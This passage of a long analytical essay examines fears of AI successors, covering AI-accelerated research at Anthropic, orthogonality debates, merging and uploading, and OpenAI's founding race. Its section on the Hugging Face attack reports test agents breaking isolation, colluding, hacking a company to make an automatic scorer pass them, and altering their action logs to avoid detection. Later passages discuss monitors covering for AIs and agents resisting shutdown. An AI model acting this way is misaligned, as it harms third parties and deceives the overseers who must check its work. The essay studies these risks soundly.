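El Louadi wrote that experiments in AI self-improvement had produced modest gains for one or two rounds before levelling off, and that humans had conceived every major new design. He found no point at which progress had begun to speed up by itself. He also compared rising research spending with shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The best models gained 16.1 points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025. This comparison is misleading because scores cannot exceed 100% and the leading models were already fairly close to that limit.

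El Louadi was right that nobody had observed a lethally misaligned AI that could not be corrected. But waiting for a clear example would be a mistake, since it might come too late to be useful. People who want to judge the danger earlier have to look for behaviors that could contribute to it, such as systems exceeding their instructions or hiding what they have done. The 2026 evidence on these behaviors and on the speed of AI progress is quite different from the evidence he had.

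### Research speed at Anthropic

METR, a California non-profit that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

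Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* give further figures, which vary considerably with the method.

| What the figure measures | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of the pace | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 to 3 | Infobae |
| Growth on Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
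| Estimates under different analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| Pace when the data include other laboratories' models | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | The Indian Express |

METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, making workers 12 times as productive does not make the company 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up 12-fold the work that originally took about 55% of the time, and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes twice as fast. Thorstad's bottlenecks could therefore explain the difference between the two numbers.

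METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. This weakens an older objection from sceptics that AI improves mainly by adding data and so has no obvious way to improve itself. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) recorded that objection and rejected it. Not everyone accepts METR's explanation. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), some researchers at rival companies complained of a lack of rigour or thought that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

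Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, says that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". METR had helped to test that model, but METR (2026) describes a preliminary evaluation with ten working days of access, much less than in the later assessment. The two findings may still be compatible. If the total pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a simple division of the credit implies that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

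According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already met it. The post also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risks, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

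El Louadi's claim that progress showed no sign of speeding up is therefore out of date, at least for one leading company and for tasks with clear answers. His claim that no machine improves itself without humans still stands. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A doubled pace does not refute Naam either, because a weak feedback loop would also make research faster for a while, and one year of data cannot show whether the gains will fade or build on one another. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

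### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

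Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Those with impossible tasks were looking for a way to make it pass them anyway. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

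The agents reasoned about other people's expectations, which is hard to reconcile with El Louadi's picture of systems without strategic awareness. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway. They believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions, so they looked for ways to change those records. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the records they evaluated. The scorer apparently did not check the records, but the agents were planning around what they expected it to detect.

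They also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. One agent became an important organiser. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received assignments traceable to it. Humans have this kind of advantage over chimpanzees, though the agents had it on a much smaller scale and used it for a much pettier purpose.

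Zador and LeCun may be right that machines have no instinct to dominate, but these agents did not need one to attack a company. They did it to get a passing score. This is good evidence that harmless-looking goals can lead to harmful means, but much weaker evidence for a takeover. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, their test rewarded hacking, at least one of the models was unusually persistent, and the aim that investigators identified was not control over people.

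There are reasons to be careful with the details. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say any important removals are marked. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR had documented dozens of incidents besides the attack, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. AI agents have taken unsanctioned actions, but nobody has documented them trying to displace humanity.

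One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The prediction that it might be the last is speculation, though Carlsmith also doubted that such warnings would be enough.

### Anthropic's own risk ratings

On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company said recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5.

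Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the claims behind that rating. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all its behaviour. If a model did, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends more on the model having acceptable aims than on people being able to stop it if it doesn't. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

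Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the new model is much less likely than recent ones to exceed the limits people set for it. The company had expanded its tests to include impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. This is encouraging and supports El Louadi's view that ordinary engineering can reduce misalignment. But a model that had learned to recognise tests could produce the same scores, so the new model's behaviour in real use will be better evidence.

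A more obedient model may also give more power to whoever commands it. In tests without Anthropic's usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious user requests less often than any other model compared. Someone who used such a model to dominate other people would not need it to have its own ambitions.

### What would change people's minds

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI disagreed mostly about what would happen next and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. This result fits the arguments about dominance fairly well, though podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts.

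LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and new discoveries to spread quickly, so that nobody gains a decisive lead. He thinks each person's AI assistant will block other AIs' attempts to manipulate them, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks such control would require software that never contained an error, and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

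LeCun's defence depends on the protecting AIs staying on our side. The agents in July were supposed to work separately, but many cooperated when it helped them pass the test. If researchers repeatedly found AI monitors covering for the systems they were supposed to watch, LeCun would have good reason to be less confident. He should also worry if agents acquired money or computing power that their tasks did not require, or tried to keep running after being told to stop. An agent that did this over months, outside any test and despite its developers' efforts to stop it, would be much closer to the displacement people fear than anything in the July attack.

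Other results should reassure Yampolskiy, even if they could never prove permanent safety. If models became much more capable over several years while unsanctioned actions became rarer in both tests and ordinary use, and independent investigators with access to the records found that people had stopped the remaining incidents early, that would suggest that control can improve along with ability.

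The pace of research will be easier to follow, provided companies publish enough evidence. If Anthropic's speed-up stays at about twofold while its AI does a growing share of the work, Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks will look more convincing. If the pace doubles again, and then doubles once more in less time, without a matching increase in staff or computing power, Naam's estimate of the feedback loop will be too low.

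## Does the fear contradict the hopes it comes with?

Some critics think the pace of AI research is irrelevant because the people who fear successors contradict themselves. These critics say transhumanists both admire and dread superior beings, and imagine a machine clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to question its own goals. They also argue that merging with machines, the transhumanists' favourite remedy, would destroy the people it was meant to save.

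### Admiring posthumans and fearing them

The complaint about admiration and dread can be put as an argument:

1. Transhumanists want people to become posthuman because posthumans would surpass us.
2. If surpassing us makes a being better than we are, it does so wherever the being came from.
3. A machine successor would surpass us.
4. So, by the transhumanists' own standard, it would be better than we are.
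5. Nobody should fear losing their place to something better.
6. So transhumanists should not fear successors.

The sociologist Steve Fuller made this kind of complaint in a 2015 essay for IEET, a think tank that Bostrom and Hughes founded. He found Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treats risk as a threat when a transhumanist should see an opportunity. Bostrom's attitude is precautionary, in that he tries to prevent the worst. Fuller prefers a "proactionary" attitude, which means looking for what a radical change might make possible.

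Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, who planned for nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kahn asked how people would live after such a war, and Fuller thinks this planning was useful even though the war never came. For example, American defence officials wanted scientists to be able to communicate after an attack, and Fuller suggests this as one way to explain the origin of the internet. He compares such planning to a vaccine, which turns a danger into a benefit.

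Kahn's planning for the aftermath is a poor model for dealing with extinction, because it helps only if somebody survives. A vaccine is likewise a poor model, because it is safe only when the dose is too weak to kill. Fuller replies that a disaster that kills many people is much more likely than one that kills everyone. He may be right, but that would show only that he and Bostrom disagree about probabilities, not that Bostrom contradicts himself.

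Fuller also asks, "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" He thinks Bostrom separates humans from machines too sharply. In Fuller's view, we are human because of the character of our minds, which might do better outside the body of an upright ape. If so, a machine with the right kind of mind could carry humanity on. But Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it is hard to count that machine as human even under Fuller's broad definition.

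The argument against transhumanists goes wrong at the fourth step, because greater ability alone does not make a being better by their standard. They want greater abilities for what people could do and enjoy with them. A machine could surpass us in every skill and use all of them to do something worthless, since intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

The fifth step is doubtful too. Someone who hopes to become a great pianist can admire another pianist's playing and still object if that pianist throws her out of her home.

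The pianist's defence works for people who want enhancement for themselves and those they love. It doesn't work as well for a transhumanist who thinks posthumans would make the universe better, whoever they were. If all that matters is that wonderful minds exist, there is little reason to object when those minds belong to machines. Bostrom comes partway to this view by defining existential risk to cover intelligent life in general. According to Hughes's *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), Bostrom is partly concerned that humanity should have descendants we would be proud to claim. Someone with only that concern can fear the paperclip machine, but they would need a further reason to object to a successor worth being proud of, such as the wrong of killing people who are alive now. Shiller had already allowed for that reason when he ruled out force.

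The charge of contradiction doesn't apply to people who never wanted posthumans, because they reject its first premise. Fukuyama and Annas and colleagues fear enhanced humans and oppose creating them, which is consistent. A more recent essay in The Nation, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, takes a similar position on machines. It accepts pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease, but opposes technologies that would turn people into digital beings. This position still requires a line between improving people and replacing them. That line could be hard to draw, since an implant that restores hearing might not differ much from one that extends it, but this difficulty doesn't make the position contradictory.

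### Faith in progress and fear of catastrophe

Hughes finds a different conflict, within what transhumanists expect of the future. Many inherited the Enlightenment idea that progress is inevitable. Condorcet wrote in 1795 that progress would never go backwards while the Earth kept its place in the universe, unless some general cataclysm intervened. But transhumanists also inherited a scientific outlook that offers no such guarantee. In 1888 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian's grandfather, warned that evolution can lead downwards as well as upwards.

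The belief that progress cannot fail contradicts the belief that AI may kill everyone, but few prominent transhumanists seem to hold both at full strength. Kurzweil is optimistic about progress and, according to Hughes, gives little weight to predictions of catastrophe. Bostrom takes those predictions seriously and denies that more powerful technology must make things better. Max More put "Perpetual Progress" first in his 1998 principles, but in 2002 he wrote that a rapid change to posthumanity was highly likely but not inevitable, and that it would take hard work and some luck.

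The movement's official statement changed in the same direction. The 1998 Transhumanist Declaration already said it would be tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life. In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board of Humanity+ (formerly the World Transhumanist Association) adopted a version that included the line "not all change is progress" and a call for heavy funding to reduce existential risks. This counts against Fuller's description of the worry as un-transhumanist, since transhumanists had written it into their declaration 17 years before he complained.

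It is even possible to support transhumanism without believing in progress at all. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, defends this position under the name "rational capitulationism". Philippe Verdoux was a pen name of Émile Torres, who had not yet turned against the movement. Torres argued that technology has often created the problems it later solves, and that the danger to humanity is growing. Bostrom had listed 23 kinds of existential risk, compared with one or two before 1945. Torres also cited three estimates:

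- The philosopher John Leslie gave a 30% chance of extinction within 500 years.
- Bostrom thought the chance of self-annihilation within 100 years was at least 25%.
- The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that intelligent life would not survive this century.

These figures are weak evidence of a rising trend. The number of risks depends on how Bostrom divides them up, and four of his 23 are "something unforeseen". Leslie's estimate, spread evenly over five centuries, comes to about 7% a century, so the three experts' estimates differ too widely to show a trend.

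The position is still consistent, because Torres thought that pursuing enhancement might make self-destruction more likely, but that giving up technology or carrying on as we are would be even more dangerous. In a companion piece, *Rational Capitulationism*, Torres (2009) remarked that the people writing about existential risks were also responsible for some implausibly utopian visions. This combination makes some sense, because if you think a technology is extremely powerful, you have reason to expect that it could do a great deal of good or harm.

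### Clever enough to win, too stupid to reconsider

Transhumanists often hope that more intelligent beings would also be wiser, and Kurzweil writes of a benevolent superintelligence that ends ageing, disease and poverty. The fear depends on the opposite possibility, that a machine could be far more intelligent than we are and still pursue something pointless. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who believe this are using the word "intelligence" in two senses. Their reasoning goes as follows:

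1. To get beyond human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a much higher level.
2. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with general intelligence could do so too.
3. Intelligence can go with any goal only if it is instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals that are already given.
4. So no single kind of intelligence would both put a machine beyond our control and leave it stuck with a terrible goal.

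Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who fear AI expect such a program to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they do not expect it to realise that it is better to keep a promise than to break one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. A program that considers only the board is harmless. To become dangerous, it has to think about things beyond the board, such as electricity and human intentions. If it can do that, they see no reason why it could not go further and ask whether Go is worth the trouble.

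They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes. The general is an unfortunate example because her flexibility still serves a fixed goal. She may give up a battle, but she does it to win a war that she never questions.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström centres his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), on this kind of point. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals. He gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which something prompts to consider protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. So it keeps the goal it has, for the same reason that the machine calculating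 pi would resist being given a better one.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the first machine adopted ecosystem protection as its goal, and promise 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeyed. The first machine would then change its goal, but for the sake of the paperclips. All this reasoning serves a goal the machine already has, so he concludes that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence.

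His reply would fail if three disputed claims about morality were all true:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent being could discover them.
- Any such being that knew them would act on them.

Häggström doubts this combination but does not rule it out, and he admits that his own argument partly assumes it is false. He also notes that even if all three claims were true, we would not necessarily be safe. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might turn our bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram than a human brain can.

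In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung questions whether the three claims would help even if philosophers accepted them. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right involves some motivation to do it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks that people who believe in moral truth are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the share smaller.

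More importantly, he argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a professor writes excellent papers on ethics but feels no inclination to behave well, a strict internalist says that the professor isn't sincerely judging anything to be wrong. Similarly, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist would conclude that it had not meant what it said, but that conclusion would not make the machine any less dangerous.

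Dung thinks that current training methods make the separation between skill and goals more than a theoretical possibility. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a measure of reward and the system learns to increase it. A program may learn to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever. It becomes very good at something nobody wanted, and this skill does not lead it to play the game properly. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack came closer to what Müller and Cannon have in mind, since they recognised that they were exceeding their task, but they carried on anyway.

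Humans do sometimes change goals they had pursued for their own sake. Häggström suggests that we do so partly because we are confused about what we want. Machines' goals may be unclear in the same way. His paperclip machine has a single, clearly defined goal, whereas a language model trained on human writing may have many half-formed aims that conflict. Such a model could well revise its aims on reflection, but the new ones would not necessarily be better.

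*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating intelligence from biology and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic. Evolution shaped perception, learning and reasoning to help organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to think that evolved intelligence comes with some values, but those values need not include concern for others, just as a crocodile's do not include the welfare of its prey.

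Müller and Cannon are right to object when someone defines superintelligence as superiority in everything, including ethics, and then assumes without argument that the machine would behave badly. Their objection is much weaker against Carlsmith, whose premises require machines that plan well and understand power but make no claim about the machines' moral insight. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage, and they say they could be wrong about the rest. Their objection also does not apply to fears that don't depend on a machine with a bad goal, such as Moravec's market or a genetic elite.

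Transhumanists who rely on Häggström and Dung weaken one reason for their own optimism. If greater intelligence doesn't make a paperclip machine kinder, it won't automatically make enhanced humans kinder either. A transhumanist who expects posthumans to be wise and generous needs another reason, perhaps that they would start with human sympathies and choose to strengthen them.

### Merging with the machines

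Many transhumanists think the way to avoid being replaced by machines is to join them. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with superintelligence, and he has warned that people who refuse to upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Musk has said that "some sort of merger" of biological and machine intelligence could stop humans from becoming obsolete, and he founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers. *Humanity's Next Leap*, from the blog Hyperdimensional, suggests that people may need to fuse more closely with machines just to keep their grasp on the world.

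In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman called merging "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will conflict, so we should want a single team whose members all care about one another. Otherwise, humans might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. He later became involved in Merge Labs, which develops links between brains and computers. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reported that the company was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched.

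Critics reply that this remedy may carry out the replacement it is supposed to prevent:

1. A remedy for being replaced must leave the people it is meant to save in existence.
2. To keep up with machines, people would eventually have to replace their brains with machinery.
3. A person whose brain has been replaced with machinery no longer exists.
4. So merging would not save people from being replaced by machines.

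The philosopher Susan Schneider has done most to develop this objection. Horgan notes in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that she calls herself a transhumanist, so she is not arguing from hostility to enhancement. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which gradually moves all of a customer's mental functions from the brain to the cloud over five years. They say that before buying it, you should ask what you are, because the process might destroy something you cannot exist without.

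### Replacing Lena's neurons

Suppose a woman called Lena buys a simpler version of the package. A machine replaces her neurons one at a time with tiny devices that respond to signals exactly as the old neurons did, while she stays awake and notices nothing. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so finishing in five years means replacing about 545 every second.

Whether she survives depends on which theory of personal identity is true. On the bodily view that Turner and Schneider call brain-based materialism, a person is essentially her body and brain. On a psychological view, a person survives as long as her memories, beliefs and character continue in the right way.

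| What happens | Bodily view | Psychological view |
|---|---|---|
| The machine replaces one neuron | Lena survives | Lena survives |
| It has replaced half of them | Unclear | Lena survives |
| It has replaced all of them, and the devices work like neurons | Lena has gone | Lena survives |
| Engineers then greatly change her memories and character | Lena had already gone | Lena may have gone |
| A clinic scans Lena and builds a copy, leaving her brain alone | Lena is the original | Both seem to qualify |

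A defender of the bodily view can say that Lena gradually ceased to exist, because a slow process can end something without a precise last step. The obvious objection is that she never reaches a moment of death. If losing one neuron does not kill her, it seems losing the next one cannot either. But the same reasoning would prove that a man who loses his hair one strand at a time never goes bald.

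Kurzweil also objects that neurons replace all their molecules within a month, so if we were particular bits of matter, we would have ceased to exist long ago. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The bodily view survives this objection if it identifies Lena with a living brain. A living brain can renew its own molecules and remain a living brain, but the 86 billion devices are not a living brain.

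On the psychological view, the slow replacement is safe only because the devices do exactly what Lena's neurons did. This also means she is no more intelligent than before, so the machines she wanted to match are still ahead of her. To catch up, she has to let engineers change how she thinks. If they change her memories and personality radically enough, even the psychological view may imply that she no longer exists. Small improvements over many years might preserve enough continuity, as growing up does, though nobody knows how much change is too much.

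The last row of the table contains the reduplication problem, a term used in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from one of Schneider's books. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, a man called Jake has a brain tumour that could kill him at any time. He pays a company to copy his mind into an android, expecting to wake up as the android. He wakes up in the scanner, still ill, while the android goes off to enjoy his new life. Both have his memories and character, but they can't both be him. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern is not enough to make someone the same person.

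Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The android would fail this requirement, because it appears somewhere else all at once. She thinks the requirement would rule out any kind of uploading as a way to survive. Lena's case is harder for Schneider, because the devices take over inside Lena's skull while Lena keeps walking around. Chalmers, in the paper where he analysed Good's argument, wrote that he would be happy to upload himself if he could do it gradually.

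Turner and Schneider also object to the idea that the mind is a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, while minds exist in time and cause bodies to move. This is true, but a program running on a particular computer is a physical process that also exists in time and makes things happen. Their objection shows that Lena is not a piece of code, but it leaves open whether she is a process that machinery could continue.

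Consciousness is a separate worry. If the devices could not be conscious, Lena's experience would fade or stop even though her behaviour stayed the same. The psychological view gives little comfort here, because most people who want to survive want to go on experiencing things, and would not be satisfied if something else had their memories.

### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar, who argued that post-persons might rightly sacrifice ordinary people, thinks we can decide about uploading without solving any of this. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that it is rational to refuse. He adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because of what you stand to lose if you wrongly disbelieve. The philosopher John Searle holds that running the right program is not enough to produce a mind. If Searle is right, people who upload themselves die and leave unthinking machines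 behind. If Kurzweil is right, they gain something, but people who refuse will still have long and healthy lives because of the medicine available by then.

Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that so many ordinary actions carry some risk of death that we can't avoid them all. The sizes of the risk and the benefit both matter. Suppose Lena can expect another 200 years if she stays biological, and 1,000 if she uploads and survives. Judged by expected years alone, uploading is worthwhile if she thinks it has more than a 20% chance of working. At 50%, it gives her 500 years on average. Agar's argument holds only if the benefit is smaller than this, or if Lena cares much more about keeping the years she has than about gaining extra ones.

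He also has to assume that refusal is safe, and the displacement argument implies that it isn't. If machines are going to make food and land unaffordable for biological people, Lena cannot count on her 200 years. Someone who will otherwise die soon has a reason to accept even a poor chance of survival, so the more seriously people take the fear of being replaced, the more reasonable it is to gamble on merging.

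### Less drastic mergers

The second premise of the argument against merging is that people would have to replace their brains. Turner and Schneider provisionally recommend biological enhancement over techniques that replace the brain's own material, and they advise humility about theories of what a person is. A drug or gene therapy that improved memory would threaten Lena's existence much less. Altman's idea of merging includes electrodes in the brain or becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", neither of which would end anyone's life by replacing neurons.

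Someone who befriends a chatbot is still an ordinary human, and it is hard to see how the friendship would stop more capable machines from taking over people's work. No matter how much it improved, a biological brain would also have to compete with machines that engineers could redesign from scratch. Mergers that are safer for the person therefore seem less likely to protect against replacement.

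Merging would not put everyone on Altman's single team either. People who could not afford it, or who agreed with Schneider about its dangers, would live alongside enhanced humans of the kind Fukuyama and Annas and colleagues feared. The Nation asks whether billionaires who already separate themselves from everyone else would let the public join them. Sharing the technology would not guarantee that those who merged cared about one another, since humans already belong to one species and still fight.

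The contradiction therefore holds for anyone who accepts the bodily view and recommends complete uploading as a way for individuals to survive. It disappears for those who accept the psychological view and proceed slowly enough. Nor does it affect people who mainly want human knowledge and values to continue, since those might survive a process that no individual survived. Schneider points out that someone who thinks the self is an illusion could still value more intelligence in the universe and want a superintelligent "successor". But that person would no longer fear replacement and would be using merging to bring it about.

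Experience might not settle who was right. Fuller thinks our main existential risk is "adaptive preference formation", in which people come to want the world they expect to get, and a later generation judges the change a success. He admits that those who did not survive the change might disagree. Asking Lena after five years would be no more useful, because she would remember buying the package and say that it had worked, and so would a replica that had taken her place.

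## Does the fear help to cause what it warns of?

A fear can be consistent and still make things worse. People who dread a dangerous successor might hurry to build a safer one, and so bring both closer. Their writing about rebellious machines might teach real machines to misbehave. If humans and machines each expected an attack, either might strike first. People frightened for long enough might also stop resisting and accept replacement.

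### Building it first

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the benefit of the world. OpenAI launched that December. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

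In a June email, Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also proposed waiting until the new laboratory had got going before releasing a public letter calling for regulation.

Much of the later correspondence is about beating DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counter-offers to OpenAI's first researchers, he proposed paying each of them $100,000 to $200,000 more a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

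The founders' main protection against such a victory was to spread AI widely. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving the research away might increase the danger, since it could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Becoming less open would reduce the danger of helping such a group, but a laboratory that kept its methods to itself and succeeded would hold the kind of power its founders had set out to prevent.

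They noticed this themselves in September 2017, while negotiating over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that the goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, but they thought Musk's terms would let Musk become a dictator too. Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI, which was the second company, after OpenAI, that fear of DeepMind had helped to start.

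These emails are mostly about a person or company controlling a powerful machine, and less about the machine itself taking control. Someone who thinks nobody could control such a machine has a reason to want it never built, but someone who fears what a rival would do with it has a reason to build it first.

Testifying in his lawsuit in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to a quarrel with Larry Page, which he said took place at a meeting in 2015 (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans.

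Only Musk's side of this conversation is on record here, and he was suing OpenAI for more than $150 billion. Altman's email of May 2015 mentions Google but not Page's views, and it suggests that the idea of a new laboratory came at least partly from Altman. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and resented the company's success without him. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it from people trying to make money on it, and later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. In May the jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict does not settle whose account is right.

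The emails are good evidence of what the founders feared, since the founders wrote them privately, years before the lawsuit. They are weaker evidence that the fear sped up AI development, because Google was already working on AI and people also start companies out of ambition. A new laboratory might even have made AI safer, if it was careful and competition did not make everyone careless.

Suppose Google, working alone, would have a 20% chance of building a disastrous machine, and a more careful laboratory, working alone, would have a 10% chance. If competition makes both hurry, those risks might rise to 30% and 20%. If each is equally likely to finish first, the chance of disaster is 25%, so the careful laboratory has raised the risk by joining. Even if it were certain to win, the risk would be 20%, the same as if it had stayed out.

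Brockman understood the danger. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". The same email sets out plans for custom chips, a massive data centre, and growth from about 40 employees at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

### Trying to slow down together

By 2026 some of the people who had wanted to win the race were asking for a way to slow it down. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories on the day of publication, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who had told Musk in July 2017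 that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" and expand its cluster from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible.

The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Fortune (2026) quotes its claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi strongly supports the request but points out that it is for preparation and that nobody is asking for a slowdown yet.

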